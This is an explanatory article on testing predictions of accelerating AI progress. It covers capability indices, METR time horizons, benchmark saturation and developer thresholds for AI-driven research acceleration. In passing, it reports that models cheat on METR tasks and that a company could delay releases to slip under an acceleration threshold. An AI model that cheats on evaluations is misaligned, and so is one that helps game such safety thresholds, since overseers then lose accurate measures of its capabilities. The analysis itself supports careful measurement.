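# Predictions that AI progress will speed up sharply within months, and how to test them

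## What these predictions claim and what they are measured against

When an AI company releases a model that is clearly better than its predecessors, executives, researchers and commentators often predict that progress will be faster in the coming months than in the months just past. Some call this "warp speed", a phrase with no agreed meaning and no single author. Checking such a prediction requires knowing what the speaker expects to rise, on what scale, and compared with which earlier period, but speakers often leave at least one of these unspecified.

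Predictions of a sharp speed-up in AI progress date back at least to April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, when the investor Chamath Palihapitiya told podcast listeners that six months of AI would equal ten to twelve years in other technologies. *Addressing doubts of AI progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, records a more careful prediction from 13 December 2024, which gave about 75% odds that the next 4.5 months would bring more public progress at the frontier than the past 18 months combined. After xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, *AI progress is about to speed up*, from the research institute Epoch AI, predicted that the coming scale-up should improve performance at least as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised reporters "extremely significant improvements in the medium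 term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*.

These similar-sounding statements make different claims. Epoch AI expected a jump in how good the next models would be, although the title refers to speed. The LessWrong bet compares progress over two periods, one four times as long as the other. Pachocki also implied a comparison by calling recent progress slow, but he put no number on either period.

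### Level, rate and acceleration

Suppose that every model has a capability score, a single number that is higher for better models. The *frontier* on a given date is the highest score any model has reached by then, so it can never fall.

A claim about the *level* concerns where the frontier will stand, for example that it will be higher in six months than today. Such a claim is nearly always true, but it doesn't specify how fast the frontier will move. The *rate of progress* is how much the score rises per unit of time, for example ten points a year. A rate can be very high and still be the same as last year's. *Acceleration* is a lasting rise in the rate. The natural way to state it is as a multiple of the rate in some earlier period, the *baseline*. At 2x, the frontier gains in six months what it used to gain in twelve.

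Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has included a claim of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises part of one threshold as overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. This specifies a baseline and a multiple, which are most of what is needed to make a claim checkable. Cotra also considers the stronger possibility that acceleration compounds, so that the rate keeps rising instead of increasing once and then levelling off.

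Some invented scores illustrate the differences. The first three score columns are in index points. In the "steady" column, the frontier gains 10 points a year. In the "level jump" column, one unusually good model adds 8 extra points between months 12 and 18, after which the old rate resumes. In the "acceleration" column, the rate doubles to 20 points a year from month 12. The last column converts the steady column into the length of task that the best model can handle, assuming that length doubles with every 5 points.

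| Month | Steady (points) | Level jump (points) | Acceleration (points) | Steady (task length, minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 6 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 20 |
| 12 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 40 |
| 18 | 115 | 123 | 120 | 80 |
| 24 | 120 | 128 | 130 | 160 |
| 30 | 125 | 133 | 140 | 320 |
| 36 | 130 | 138 | 150 | 640 |

In the last column, task length grows by 320 minutes between months 30 and 36, more than in the previous thirty months combined (310). Somebody living through this would feel that progress had never been so fast, and would have felt the same at months 12 and 24. But these are the models in the steady column, where the doubling time never changes. The latest gain always looks enormous under exponential growth because each doubling adds more than all the earlier ones together.

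The choice of scale matters for real predictions. The LessWrong bet is that the next 4.5 months will bring more progress than the past 18. Suppose progress were measured in minutes of task length, though the author had other measurable criteria in mind. If task length doubles every d months at a constant pace, the next 4.5 months add more minutes than the past 18 whenever 2^(4.5/d) − 1 is greater than 1 − 2^(−18/d). This holds for any doubling time below about 4.75 months, so the bet could come true without any acceleration. On an index with evenly spaced points, the bet would require a rate of progress more than four times the earlier average.

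At first, the level jump can also look like a larger acceleration than the real one. At month 18, the frontier is higher in the level-jump column than in the acceleration column. Measured from month 12, the level-jump frontier has risen 13 points in half a year, where the old rate would have given 5, so progress appears to have accelerated 2.6x. The apparent acceleration drops to 1.8x over the year to month 24 and 1.4x over the two years to month 36, and it keeps falling towards 1x, while the acceleration column stays at 2x. The surprising model fits both cases, so only later scores can be used to distinguish them.

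A jump still matters, because eight points at 10 points a year are almost ten months of progress, and every later score in that column arrives almost ten months early. But it does not make progress in the following months any faster. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the question of whether Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, reflects a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend, since two months appear to have brought what would normally take half a year.

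### Benchmarks, the ECI and the AECI

So far we have assumed a capability score. In practice, researchers use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's result is usually the percentage it gets right.

As Epoch AI explains, a benchmark can only rank models that score between 0% and 100%, because bad and extremely bad models both get 0%, and good and extremely good models both get 100%. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best scores are so close to the top that they no longer separate better models from worse. Epoch AI estimates that this tends to happen within one to three years, which is a short time for a benchmark that has to cover both a baseline and the period after it.

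The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is Epoch AI's way around the problem. It gives each model one score, inferred from its results on many benchmarks. Statisticians call such a score latent: nobody observes it directly, and one works it out from things that people can observe, much as a chess player's Elo rating comes out of wins and losses. The method assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and assumes that they produce the observed results through an S-shaped curve. In its simplest form the curve is

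expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model at 150 then scores 88%, one at 160 scores 98% and one at 170 scores 99.8%. Improving from 140 to 150 therefore adds 38 percentage points to the score, while an equal gain in capability from 160 to 170 adds fewer than two.

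A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the results. Not every model has to take every test. If model A took an easy and a medium benchmark, and model B took the medium one and a hard one, their results on the medium benchmark put all three benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks this way and requires at least four results before it lists a model. In its data, one setting of GPT-5 mini answered 78% of the problems correctly on a mock version of an American school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. Its single capability score, an ECI of about 142, has to account for both results.

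The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, and there is no maximum score. The spacing is meant to be even, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A slope in points per year is as arbitrary as the points, but acceleration is measured by the ratio of two slopes, which doesn't depend on the choice of units. Because the fit uses all the data at once, new results can slightly shift the scores, even for old models, so comparisons between two periods should use scores from the same edition.

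A rate on this scale can be calculated from the scores and dates of two models. In the table that Epoch AI publishes with its frontier trend, o1, from December 2024, has 142.67 points and o3, from April 2025, has 147.06. That is a gain of 4.4 points in 120 days, or about 13 points a year. Epoch AI's own figure, from a line through all the frontier models since September 2024, is 14 points a year. The two figures agree partly by luck, because two models are too few to establish a rate. Going from o1-mini, released in September 2024 with 136.64 points, to o1 gives 23 points a year.

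Anthropic has built its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on capabilities and risks released with the model, describes it. The AECI uses Epoch AI's statistical method but different data. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of which outsiders cannot see. Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with ECI scores because only a few models and tests link the internal results to the public ones. Readers can still compare different periods within the AECI.

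The AECI matters because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do, has since used it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, measured the company's progress in AECI points and covered models that Anthropic had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The public ECI depends on models that outsiders can test or whose developers have published results, so it will usually show a change inside a company later than an internal index does.

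### Time horizons

METR's own measure uses a unit that needs no index, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR times human experts on a range of tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and calculates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* recounts that the tasks in the original study came from three collections. They ranged from fragments of software work that take a person between one and thirty seconds up to research problems on which most experts can make progress given a full eight hours. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, an early version of GPT-4 about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about fifty minutes.

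A 50% horizon of fifty minutes means that the model fails half the time on test tasks that take a person fifty minutes. The model itself may finish much sooner or later. Because of this failure rate, and because the test tasks are mostly tidy pieces of software work, one can't count on the model to complete any given fifty-minute job.

METR reports both a 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, and an 80% time horizon, at which it succeeds four times out of five. The 80% horizon is far shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 50% figure was a record at the time, but the 80% figure was about the same as for older models. A prediction about "the time horizon" that does not name the success rate can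 therefore be right by one measure and wrong by the other.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of fifty minutes is 1,500 times GPT-2's two seconds. On an ordinary chart where fifty minutes is ten centimetres high, GPT-4 reaches one centimetre and GPT-2 less than a tenth of a millimetre. Such a chart appears to show years of almost no progress followed by a sudden surge, whether or not the growth rate has changed. Researchers therefore plot horizons on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and acceleration as a line that bends upwards and stays steeper. In the terms used above, the score is the logarithm of the horizon, and the rate of progress is the number of doublings a year.

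The slope still has to be measured, because it is hard to judge by eye. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, plots the revenue of frontier AI companies on a log chart, and the line looks fairly straight. But revenue grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in the part of 2026 he had data for, which is 1.7, 2.2 and 3 doublings a year. Todd attributes much of this increase to the mix of companies. OpenAI has been growing at 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic at 10x, so total revenue growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth does. The same could happen to any frontier made up of several companies' models.

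People usually quote the slope of the horizon trend as a doubling time. If the horizon doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year. A doubling time of 207 days therefore gives yearly growth of 2^1.76, or about 3.4 times. The table shows the same calculation for doubling times of 120 and 89 days, and adds the growth over 120 days, roughly the four months that such a prediction might cover.

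| Doubling time | Doublings a year | Growth in a year | Growth in 120 days | Rate relative to 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 1.76 | 3.4x | 1.5x | 1x |
| 120 days | 3.04 | 8.2x | 2.0x | 1.7x |
| 89 days | 4.10 | 17x | 2.5x | 2.3x |

The yearly factors exaggerate the differences in pace. Going from 3.4x to 17x a year shortens the doubling time from 207 days to 89, which makes the line on a log scale 2.3 times as steep, even though the yearly factor is five times as large. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts the older pace at about 3x a year, from a doubling time of seven months, and a newer one at about 10x. A pace of 10x a year means a doubling time of 110 days, so the acceleration between the two is a little under 2x.

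Doubling times and index points can be roughly compared. According to Epoch AI, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the METR horizon when the ECI launched, and the last column of the invented table uses that rate. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or a doubling time of 130 days, and the 8-point jump in the same table is a threefold increase in task length. After 120 days, the fastest doubling time above gives a horizon only 1.7 times as long as the slowest does, so one model with a jump that large, released at the right moment, would be enough to make the slow trend look like the fast one.

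## Stating the prediction so that it can fail

A speaker can guard against that mistake by saying in advance what outcome, by what date, would make the prediction wrong. The Decoder's report of Pachocki's promises gives no dates for his "short term" and "medium term", so almost any series of releases would fit those promises.

### The parts of a testable prediction

A prediction of acceleration needs eight parts: a measure, a baseline with its rate, the size of the acceleration, a window with a start and an end, the models that count, the source used to judge the result, a probability, and the results that would count against it.

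The baseline has to be a closed period. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) explain in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that if the baseline keeps adding new models, a continuous acceleration raises the baseline too, and nobody may ever observe a break. For example, if the rate of progress grows by 20% every year, comparing each year with the one before will always show a 1.2x increase, even though the rate more than doubles in four years.

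The size of a predicted acceleration and its time window depend on each other. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 index points a year, doubling the rate for six months would add 7 points, which a single good model could supply. Doubling it for two years would add 28 points, which would take several good models.

The choice of models can matter as much as the multiple. The frontier may include every company or only one, and it may include or exclude models that have been trained but not released. To find out what more computing power had done for Grok 3, Epoch AI compared it with xAI's own Grok 2, because a comparison with rivals would also have reflected xAI's weaker algorithms. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate of acceleration for Anthropic falls from roughly 2x to 1.4x when models from other companies are included.

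A forecast can express probability through a median, the value that the result is equally likely to land above or below. In the same article of February 2025, Epoch AI's median forecasts for the best scores at the end of that year were 75% on FrontierMath and 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. These are good predictions of how high scores will be, with a measure, a date and a probability, but they have no baseline, so they can't settle whether progress became faster.

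People most often leave out what would count against the prediction. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a LessWrong post written around the start of 2025, describes a slow and a fast future and lists signs of each. Another major step in reasoning models during 2025 would support the fast one. If o3 turned out to be inconsistent on release, and the benefits outside maths, science and coding stayed limited, that would support the slow one. Some of the signs, such as whether o3 "consistently wows people", are too vague to settle an argument, but a reader can tell which future each result would support.

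### Three reasons for a speed-up, and the trace each would leave

The reason behind a prediction affects how to test it. After a release, people usually offer one of three.

One possible reason for a speedup is that the new model is a better base for further training. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI is probably optimistic about GPT-5.5 because it could become the foundation for a new generation of reasoning models, as GPT-4o was for o1, o3 and o4-mini. Developers can make such improvements without training another large model from scratch, so a series of gains should follow within months. But further training can improve a base model only so much, and once developers reach that limit, progress should return to its earlier trend.

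Anyone who predicts acceleration for this reason is predicting a temporary speedup, so the test needs a second window after the first to check whether progress slows again. The early o-series may show this pattern, with gains of 23 points a year from o1-mini to o1 and then about 13 from o1 to o3. This is weak evidence, though, because o1-mini was a smaller, cheaper model, which exaggerates the first gain.

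Another reason is that computing power arrives in bursts. Epoch AI gives several causes. Algorithms keep improving, so a company that waits gets more from the same hardware. Each tenfold increase in scale needs new engineering, and some training runs fail. A cluster also lasts for years while a training run takes months, so a model that costs $300 million to train may need $3 billion of equipment up front. Many of these constraints affect all companies at once, which is how Epoch AI explains a pause of about two years after GPT-4.

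Its arithmetic shows that a burst raises the measured rate only temporarily. If algorithms double in efficiency every 5 months, a tenfold increase in compute equals log₂(10) × 5, or about 17 months of algorithmic progress. Together with the 10 months of ordinary progress that remained in 2025, that would make 27 months of progress in 10 months, a rate of 2.7x. If progress then returned to 1x for a year, the average over the 22 months would be 1.8x, and it would keep falling for as long as progress stayed at 1x.

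The baseline is a problem here too, because the 2.7x figure compares a burst with a pause. Under the same assumptions, the whole cycle, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the end of 2025, had 50 months of progress in 33 months, or 1.5x the pace of the pause. The burst was only 1.8x as fast as that average. So if the predicted speed-up comes from a compute build-up, the baseline should cover a complete cycle, and the window should extend into the next pause.

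The third reason is that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. Better models would then help produce still better ones, and the rate of progress would keep rising instead of returning to trend. This could have the largest consequences of the three, but it might be the hardest to see at first. Suppose the rate starts at 14 points a year and rises by 10% every quarter. In the first six months, the frontier gains about 7.4 points instead of 7, a difference too small to tell from noise. After two years, the rate has more than doubled.

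A sharp speed-up would show first inside the companies. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* says the most important question is probably how much AI is accelerating AI research, and that outsiders are unlikely to be able to see the answer. METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change of pace, but thinks the internal models rule this out. A prediction that counts only public models may therefore fail at six months even if AI is accelerating AI research. Whoever makes the prediction has to allow for the delay before models are released or name an internal source.

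Faster research also doesn't guarantee faster progress. In the LessWrong post's slow scenario, AI doubles the speed of researchers looking for new ideas, but training new models also gets harder, and budgets may grow more slowly. Progress then doesn't accelerate, even though AI is helping.

At six months, any of the three mechanisms could have put the frontier ahead of trend. Over the following six months, the rate of progress should be near its old level if the cause was a new base model, at or below the long-run average if it was a burst of compute, and higher still if it was self-reinforcing AI research.

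### How developers word their thresholds

Developers have had to put claims of this kind in writing because their safety frameworks link certain capabilities to stronger precautions. Three of these frameworks have a threshold for acceleration. The wording below comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). The OpenAI and Google DeepMind wording is as quoted by Anterola and colleagues.

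| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rises | Aggregate AI capabilities | Models, by one generation at a time (o1 to o3) | "AI progress" |
| Baseline | The rate expected without much help from AI, and the fastest extended rate observed without it | Equivalent progress in 2024 | "historical rates" |
| Size | 2x | 5x | "substantially accelerating" |
| Duration | A year's progress serves as the yardstick | "several months" | None |
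| Cause | Plausibly, in large part, the automation of research or engineering | The model | Use of the model in AI development |

Google DeepMind's wording is the loosest. Two people could agree on every benchmark score and still disagree on whether progress had accelerated "substantially", or on which years count as historical. But the wording does require that the acceleration come from developers using the model to speed up their work.

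OpenAI specifies a year and a multiple, and gives an example of a generation, but the example doesn't quite match the multiple. A step from o1 to o3 every four weeks, the pace OpenAI mentions, would be about 57 points a year on Epoch AI's index, or 4.3 times the actual pace between those two models in Epoch AI's table. The phrase "several months" is a bigger problem, because it could mean three months or six, and six would require twice as much extra progress.

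Anthropic's version is the most careful, but even its first wording was ambiguous. In February 2026, the threshold was to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. The two differ because twice the research effort need not bring twice the progress. Anthropic (2026) explained the ambiguity when it changed the text in April, and chose the rate of progress.

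A footnote gives the arithmetic for the doubling, which squares the yearly scale-up. If a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the effective scale-up is 9x. At double the rate, one year contains two such years of progress, so the scale-up is 9 × 9, or 81x, not 18x.

In July, Anthropic revised the threshold again. The April wording compared progress only with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe. Suppose the fastest earlier rate was 14 points a year, progress would by now have slowed to 7 without AI, and AI keeps it at 14. The April wording counts that as 2x, even though the rate hasn't changed. Anthropic decided that such a case should not cross the threshold, because a steady trend gives little reason to expect acceleration later. Progress now also has to be twice the fastest rate Anthropic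 has observed over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions. In the example above, that comparison gives 1x. In its note on the change, Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Automation need only be a "plausible" cause of much of the doubling, which is a low bar. The doubling can also be one that Anthropic will "observe or expect", so a forecast is enough. When Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, it relied on expected future models, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Counting forecasts makes sense for a safety rule, because benchmark scores reveal an acceleration only after the research behind it is done. A public prediction can't count forecasts, because expecting faster progress would then be enough to confirm it.

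### From a threshold to a benchmark test

Anterola and colleagues try to turn all three thresholds into one test that an outsider could apply. A model crosses their line if it causes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. The rate comes from two models by the same company:

r = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old)

Here C is the score on a capability index, preferably the ECI, and t is the release date. The baseline rate, r₀, comes from the company's earlier trend. The new model crosses the threshold if r/r₀ is at least 5 and the two releases are at least three months apart. If a company releases models more often than that, the comparison uses its most recent frontier model that is at least three months older than the new one.

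They justify 5x for three months by counting extra progress. Anthropic's 2x for a year gives twelve extra months of progress. OpenAI's 5x gives four extra months for each month it lasts, so three months also give twelve. The two thresholds match only if "several months" means three and progress in 2024 ran at the same rate as from 2018 to 2024. If "several months" means six, OpenAI's threshold would require two extra years of progress.

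The more serious problem is that the two tests aren't equivalent, even though they require the same amount of extra progress. A company that went five times as fast for three months and then returned to trend would make two years of progress in one year, so it would also reach Anthropic's 2x. But a company that progressed at a steady 2x for three years would end up three years ahead of its old trend with r/r₀ at 2 the whole time, so the r/r₀ test would miss the lasting doubling that Anthropic describes.

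The worked example compares Claude Mythos Preview, given 161 points on Anthropic's version of the index, with Claude Opus 4.5, which had 145 points and came out 134 days earlier. The gain works out to 43.6 points a year. The baseline is the step from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 16 points in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, well short of 5. Replacing Opus 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only 61 days before Mythos Preview, raises the ratio to 3.29. To reach 5x over the 134 days, Mythos Preview would have had to score 175.

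The same figures would have met a 2x threshold, at least on speed. They are given to two decimal places but are less precise than that. Anterola and colleagues took the scores from the PDF of Anthropic's system card and warn of some imprecision. If each of the four scores were off by one point, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.4. Their method uses a trend line through a company's scores in a fixed period, but the example takes its baseline from two models, one of them from 2025.

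A rate taken from two models also can't distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting acceleration. At that baseline, a model that gained 20.5 points in three months would trigger the test even if the next three models fell back to the old pace. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The test doesn't show that AI caused the speed-up. It is backward-looking, since the gain came before the new model was available to help with research. Scores can depend on the software around a model and on how much computing it may use per task. A company could delay a release to lower its measured rate, in which case outside auditors might have to examine unreleased models.

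### A prediction worked out in full

Suppose that on 31 December 2026, just after a major release, somebody says that the next six months will be warp speed. Epoch AI's frontier trend since September 2024 supplies a baseline of 14 points a year, which is 7 points in six months. The speaker also has to put a size on "warp speed". Take 2x, or 14 points. The prediction could then read:

> The highest ECI score among publicly released models from any company will be at least 14 points higher on 30 June 2027 than on 31 December 2026. Both scores will be taken from Epoch AI's table of 31 July 2027. The probability that this prediction comes true is 60%.

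The starting score includes the model that prompted the remark, so that model can't also count as a gain. The extra month gives Epoch AI time to score the last releases, and using one edition of the table for both dates removes the effect of rescaling. A gain of less than 14 points counts against the prediction, however impressive the models felt to use.

This prediction tests whether progress was fast during the six months. Testing whether they began a lasting acceleration requires a second prediction, for example a 35% probability that the frontier gains at least 28 points by 31 December 2027. If the frontier gained 14 points by June but only 21 by December, the first prediction would be right and the second wrong, and a new base model or a burst of compute would explain the result better than a rate that keeps rising.

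The 60% is useful even for a single prediction. Suppose a sceptic who expects the old pace to continue gives the same result a 10% chance. A hit is then six times as likely on the speaker's view as on the sceptic's, while a miss is a little over twice as likely on the sceptic's view. A listener who started out trusting both equally should put 86% on the speaker's view after a hit and 31% after a miss. Without the probabilities, each side could claim afterwards to have expected the result.

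Suppose the frontier gains 12 points by the end of June. Another model brings the total gain to 17 points in July, and the total reaches 19 by December. The model that prompted the prediction had added 6 points on the day of its release. These gains are invented, as is the baseline of 10 points a year, which represents a longer period that includes slower years. The baseline of 23 is the step from o1-mini to o1.

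| Version of the prediction | Gain (points) | Months | Rate (points a year) | Baseline (points a year) | Acceleration | At least 2x? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 12 | 6 | 24 | 14 | 1.7x | No |
| Longer, slower baseline | 12 | 6 | 24 | 10 | 2.4x | Yes |
| Fastest earlier step as baseline | 12 | 6 | 24 | 23 | 1.0x | No |
| Window opens just before the release | 18 | 6 | 36 | 14 | 2.6x | Yes |
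| Window closes a month later | 17 | 7 | 29 | 14 | 2.1x | Yes |
| Window lasts a year | 19 | 12 | 19 | 14 | 1.4x | No |

The models and scores are the same in every row. Someone who chose the baseline or the window in 2028, after seeing the scores, could defend either verdict using only correct numbers. Starting the window just before the release is probably the easiest mistake to make in good faith, because the new model is what made people feel that progress was speeding up.

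Analysts with far more data face the same problem. Lorica reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline and cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were a fifth faster than METR measured, its central estimate would fall from 1.9x to 1.6x, even though Anthropic's models would be improving just as fast.

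## Choosing a measure that can show a speed-up

Fixing the baseline in advance helps little if the measure exaggerates progress in one part of its range. Scores on any single benchmark do this because they rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even when models improve at a constant rate.

### How one benchmark turns steady progress into a burst

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the ECI, which uses an S-curve. Suppose the curve has a slope of 1, and x is a model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose also that the best model starts four units below the difficulty and the frontier gains one unit every quarter.

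| Quarter | Capability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in the quarter (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | |
| 1 | −3 | 5% | 3 |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 7 |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 15 |

Capability rises at a constant rate throughout the year, but the score rises by 10 percentage points in the first half and 38 in the second. Measuring progress in percentage points would therefore show an acceleration of almost 4x. The same measure would show a slowdown in the last quarter, when the quarterly gain drops from 23 points to 15.

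This mistake is easy to make with new benchmarks. Their designers usually want them to be hard for current models, so the first scores are near the bottom of the curve and the steep stretch is still to come. When the tasks are closer in difficulty, the slope is steeper and models cross that stretch faster. On the curve above, climbing from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 units, or about 13 months. If the slope were twice as steep, the climb would take under seven months. Ho and colleagues therefore warn that even several benchmarks saturating in quick succession can be misleading.

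For a single benchmark, the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), is a partial remedy. It turns a score p back into the x that produced it, so that equal gains in capability become equal steps. Some scores must first be adjusted for guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing yields 25% on average, so a score of 30% is only a fifteenth of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, shows how much the conversion can matter. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the best score was 0.50% at its launch in March 2026, 30.16% on 24 July and 62.7% on 3 September. The last score comes from the foundation's Standard harness, the software it uses to compare models on equal terms.

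| Date (2026) | Best score | Logit | Percentage points a month | Logit units a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.50% | −5.3 | | |
| 24 July | 30.16% | −0.8 | 7 | 1.1 |
| 3 September | 62.7% | 0.5 | 24 | 1.0 |

In percentage points, progress became more than three times as fast after July. On the logit scale, it slowed very slightly.

Three scores can't establish a steady rate either. They come from three models by two companies, and the benchmark is too new to have an earlier baseline. Small differences between scores near 0% also change the rate a lot. A first score of 0.25% instead of 0.50% would raise the first rate from 1.1 to 1.3 units a month. Claude Opus 4.6, which got the first score, came out on 5 February, several weeks before the benchmark did. Counting from the model's release lowers the first rate to 0.8, and the same scores then show an acceleration of about 1.3x. The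 rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is real, but it is poor evidence that the pace changed.

### Where time horizons run out

METR's time horizon has a ceiling, even though it isn't a percentage score. METR fits an S-curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, and the fit needs failures. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little to limit the estimate from above. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 from two months earlier, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

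The low end of that interval would mean Opus 4.6 was no better than GPT-5.2, while the high end would mean the horizon had doubled about three and a half times in two months. If horizons double every four months, the interval covers about 15 months of progress. David Rein of METR stressed that the estimate is very noisy. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

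Claude Mythos Preview then reached the upper end of the range METR's task suite can measure. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* notes that METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours, because the suite has few tasks that long, and cautioned that measurements at that level are noisy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the suite "nearly saturated".

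A lower bound is almost useless for testing acceleration. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, and Mythos Preview's, 61 days later, is known only to be at least 16 hours. A horizon of exactly 16 hours would imply a doubling time of 147 days, which is slower than the trend since 2024, while a horizon of 48 hours would imply a doubling time of about a month.

Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite lacks hard enough tasks only at the 50% success rate. At 80%, the existing tasks leave plenty of room to measure longer horizons. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours. The choice of success rate can also change whether a model appears to be above the trend. One reader in the discussion under *METR Time Horizons* observed that Opus 4.6, which had jumped above the 50% trend, lay almost exactly on the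 80% trend through o3 and GPT-5.2.

The 80% horizon has a weakness of its own, because it also depends on how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's kind of curve, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^a, where h is the 50% horizon and a is the steepness. Odds of 80% are 4 to 1, so

80% horizon = h × 4^(−1/a).

For Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, the steepness a is about 0.58. If a later model had the same 50% horizon but a steepness of 0.7, its 80% horizon would be 40 minutes, almost 50% longer. That model would be more dependable on short tasks but no more able to do longer ones. This may be a valuable improvement, but forecasters should specify which kind of improvement they mean.

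The result also depends on how the tester scores cheating. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR published three values, each treating cheating runs differently. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The tasks are beyond its 50% horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. If models cheat more often than they used to, a lenient rule will also make the trend steeper.

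Revisions by METR have also moved the trend. In January 2026, METR replaced part of the suite, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR (2026) thinks the new tasks probably reflect a slightly different trend because their mix of difficulty is slightly different. Comparing the old published rate with the new one would show a 1.2x acceleration caused entirely by the change of tasks. In March, METR corrected a modelling error, which cut the values of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. A cut of that size to only the last model in a one-year series would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days to 97.

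METR has since extended the suite in an update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

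Longer tasks raise the highest time horizon a suite can measure, but they are harder to time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR uses expert estimates or the times from its quality checks where it lacks reliable human times. If experts overestimate how long the longest tasks take by a factor of two, a model that can complete those tasks appears to have gained an extra doubling. A test of acceleration can use a horizon from the new suite only if the baseline models have also been tested on the new tasks.

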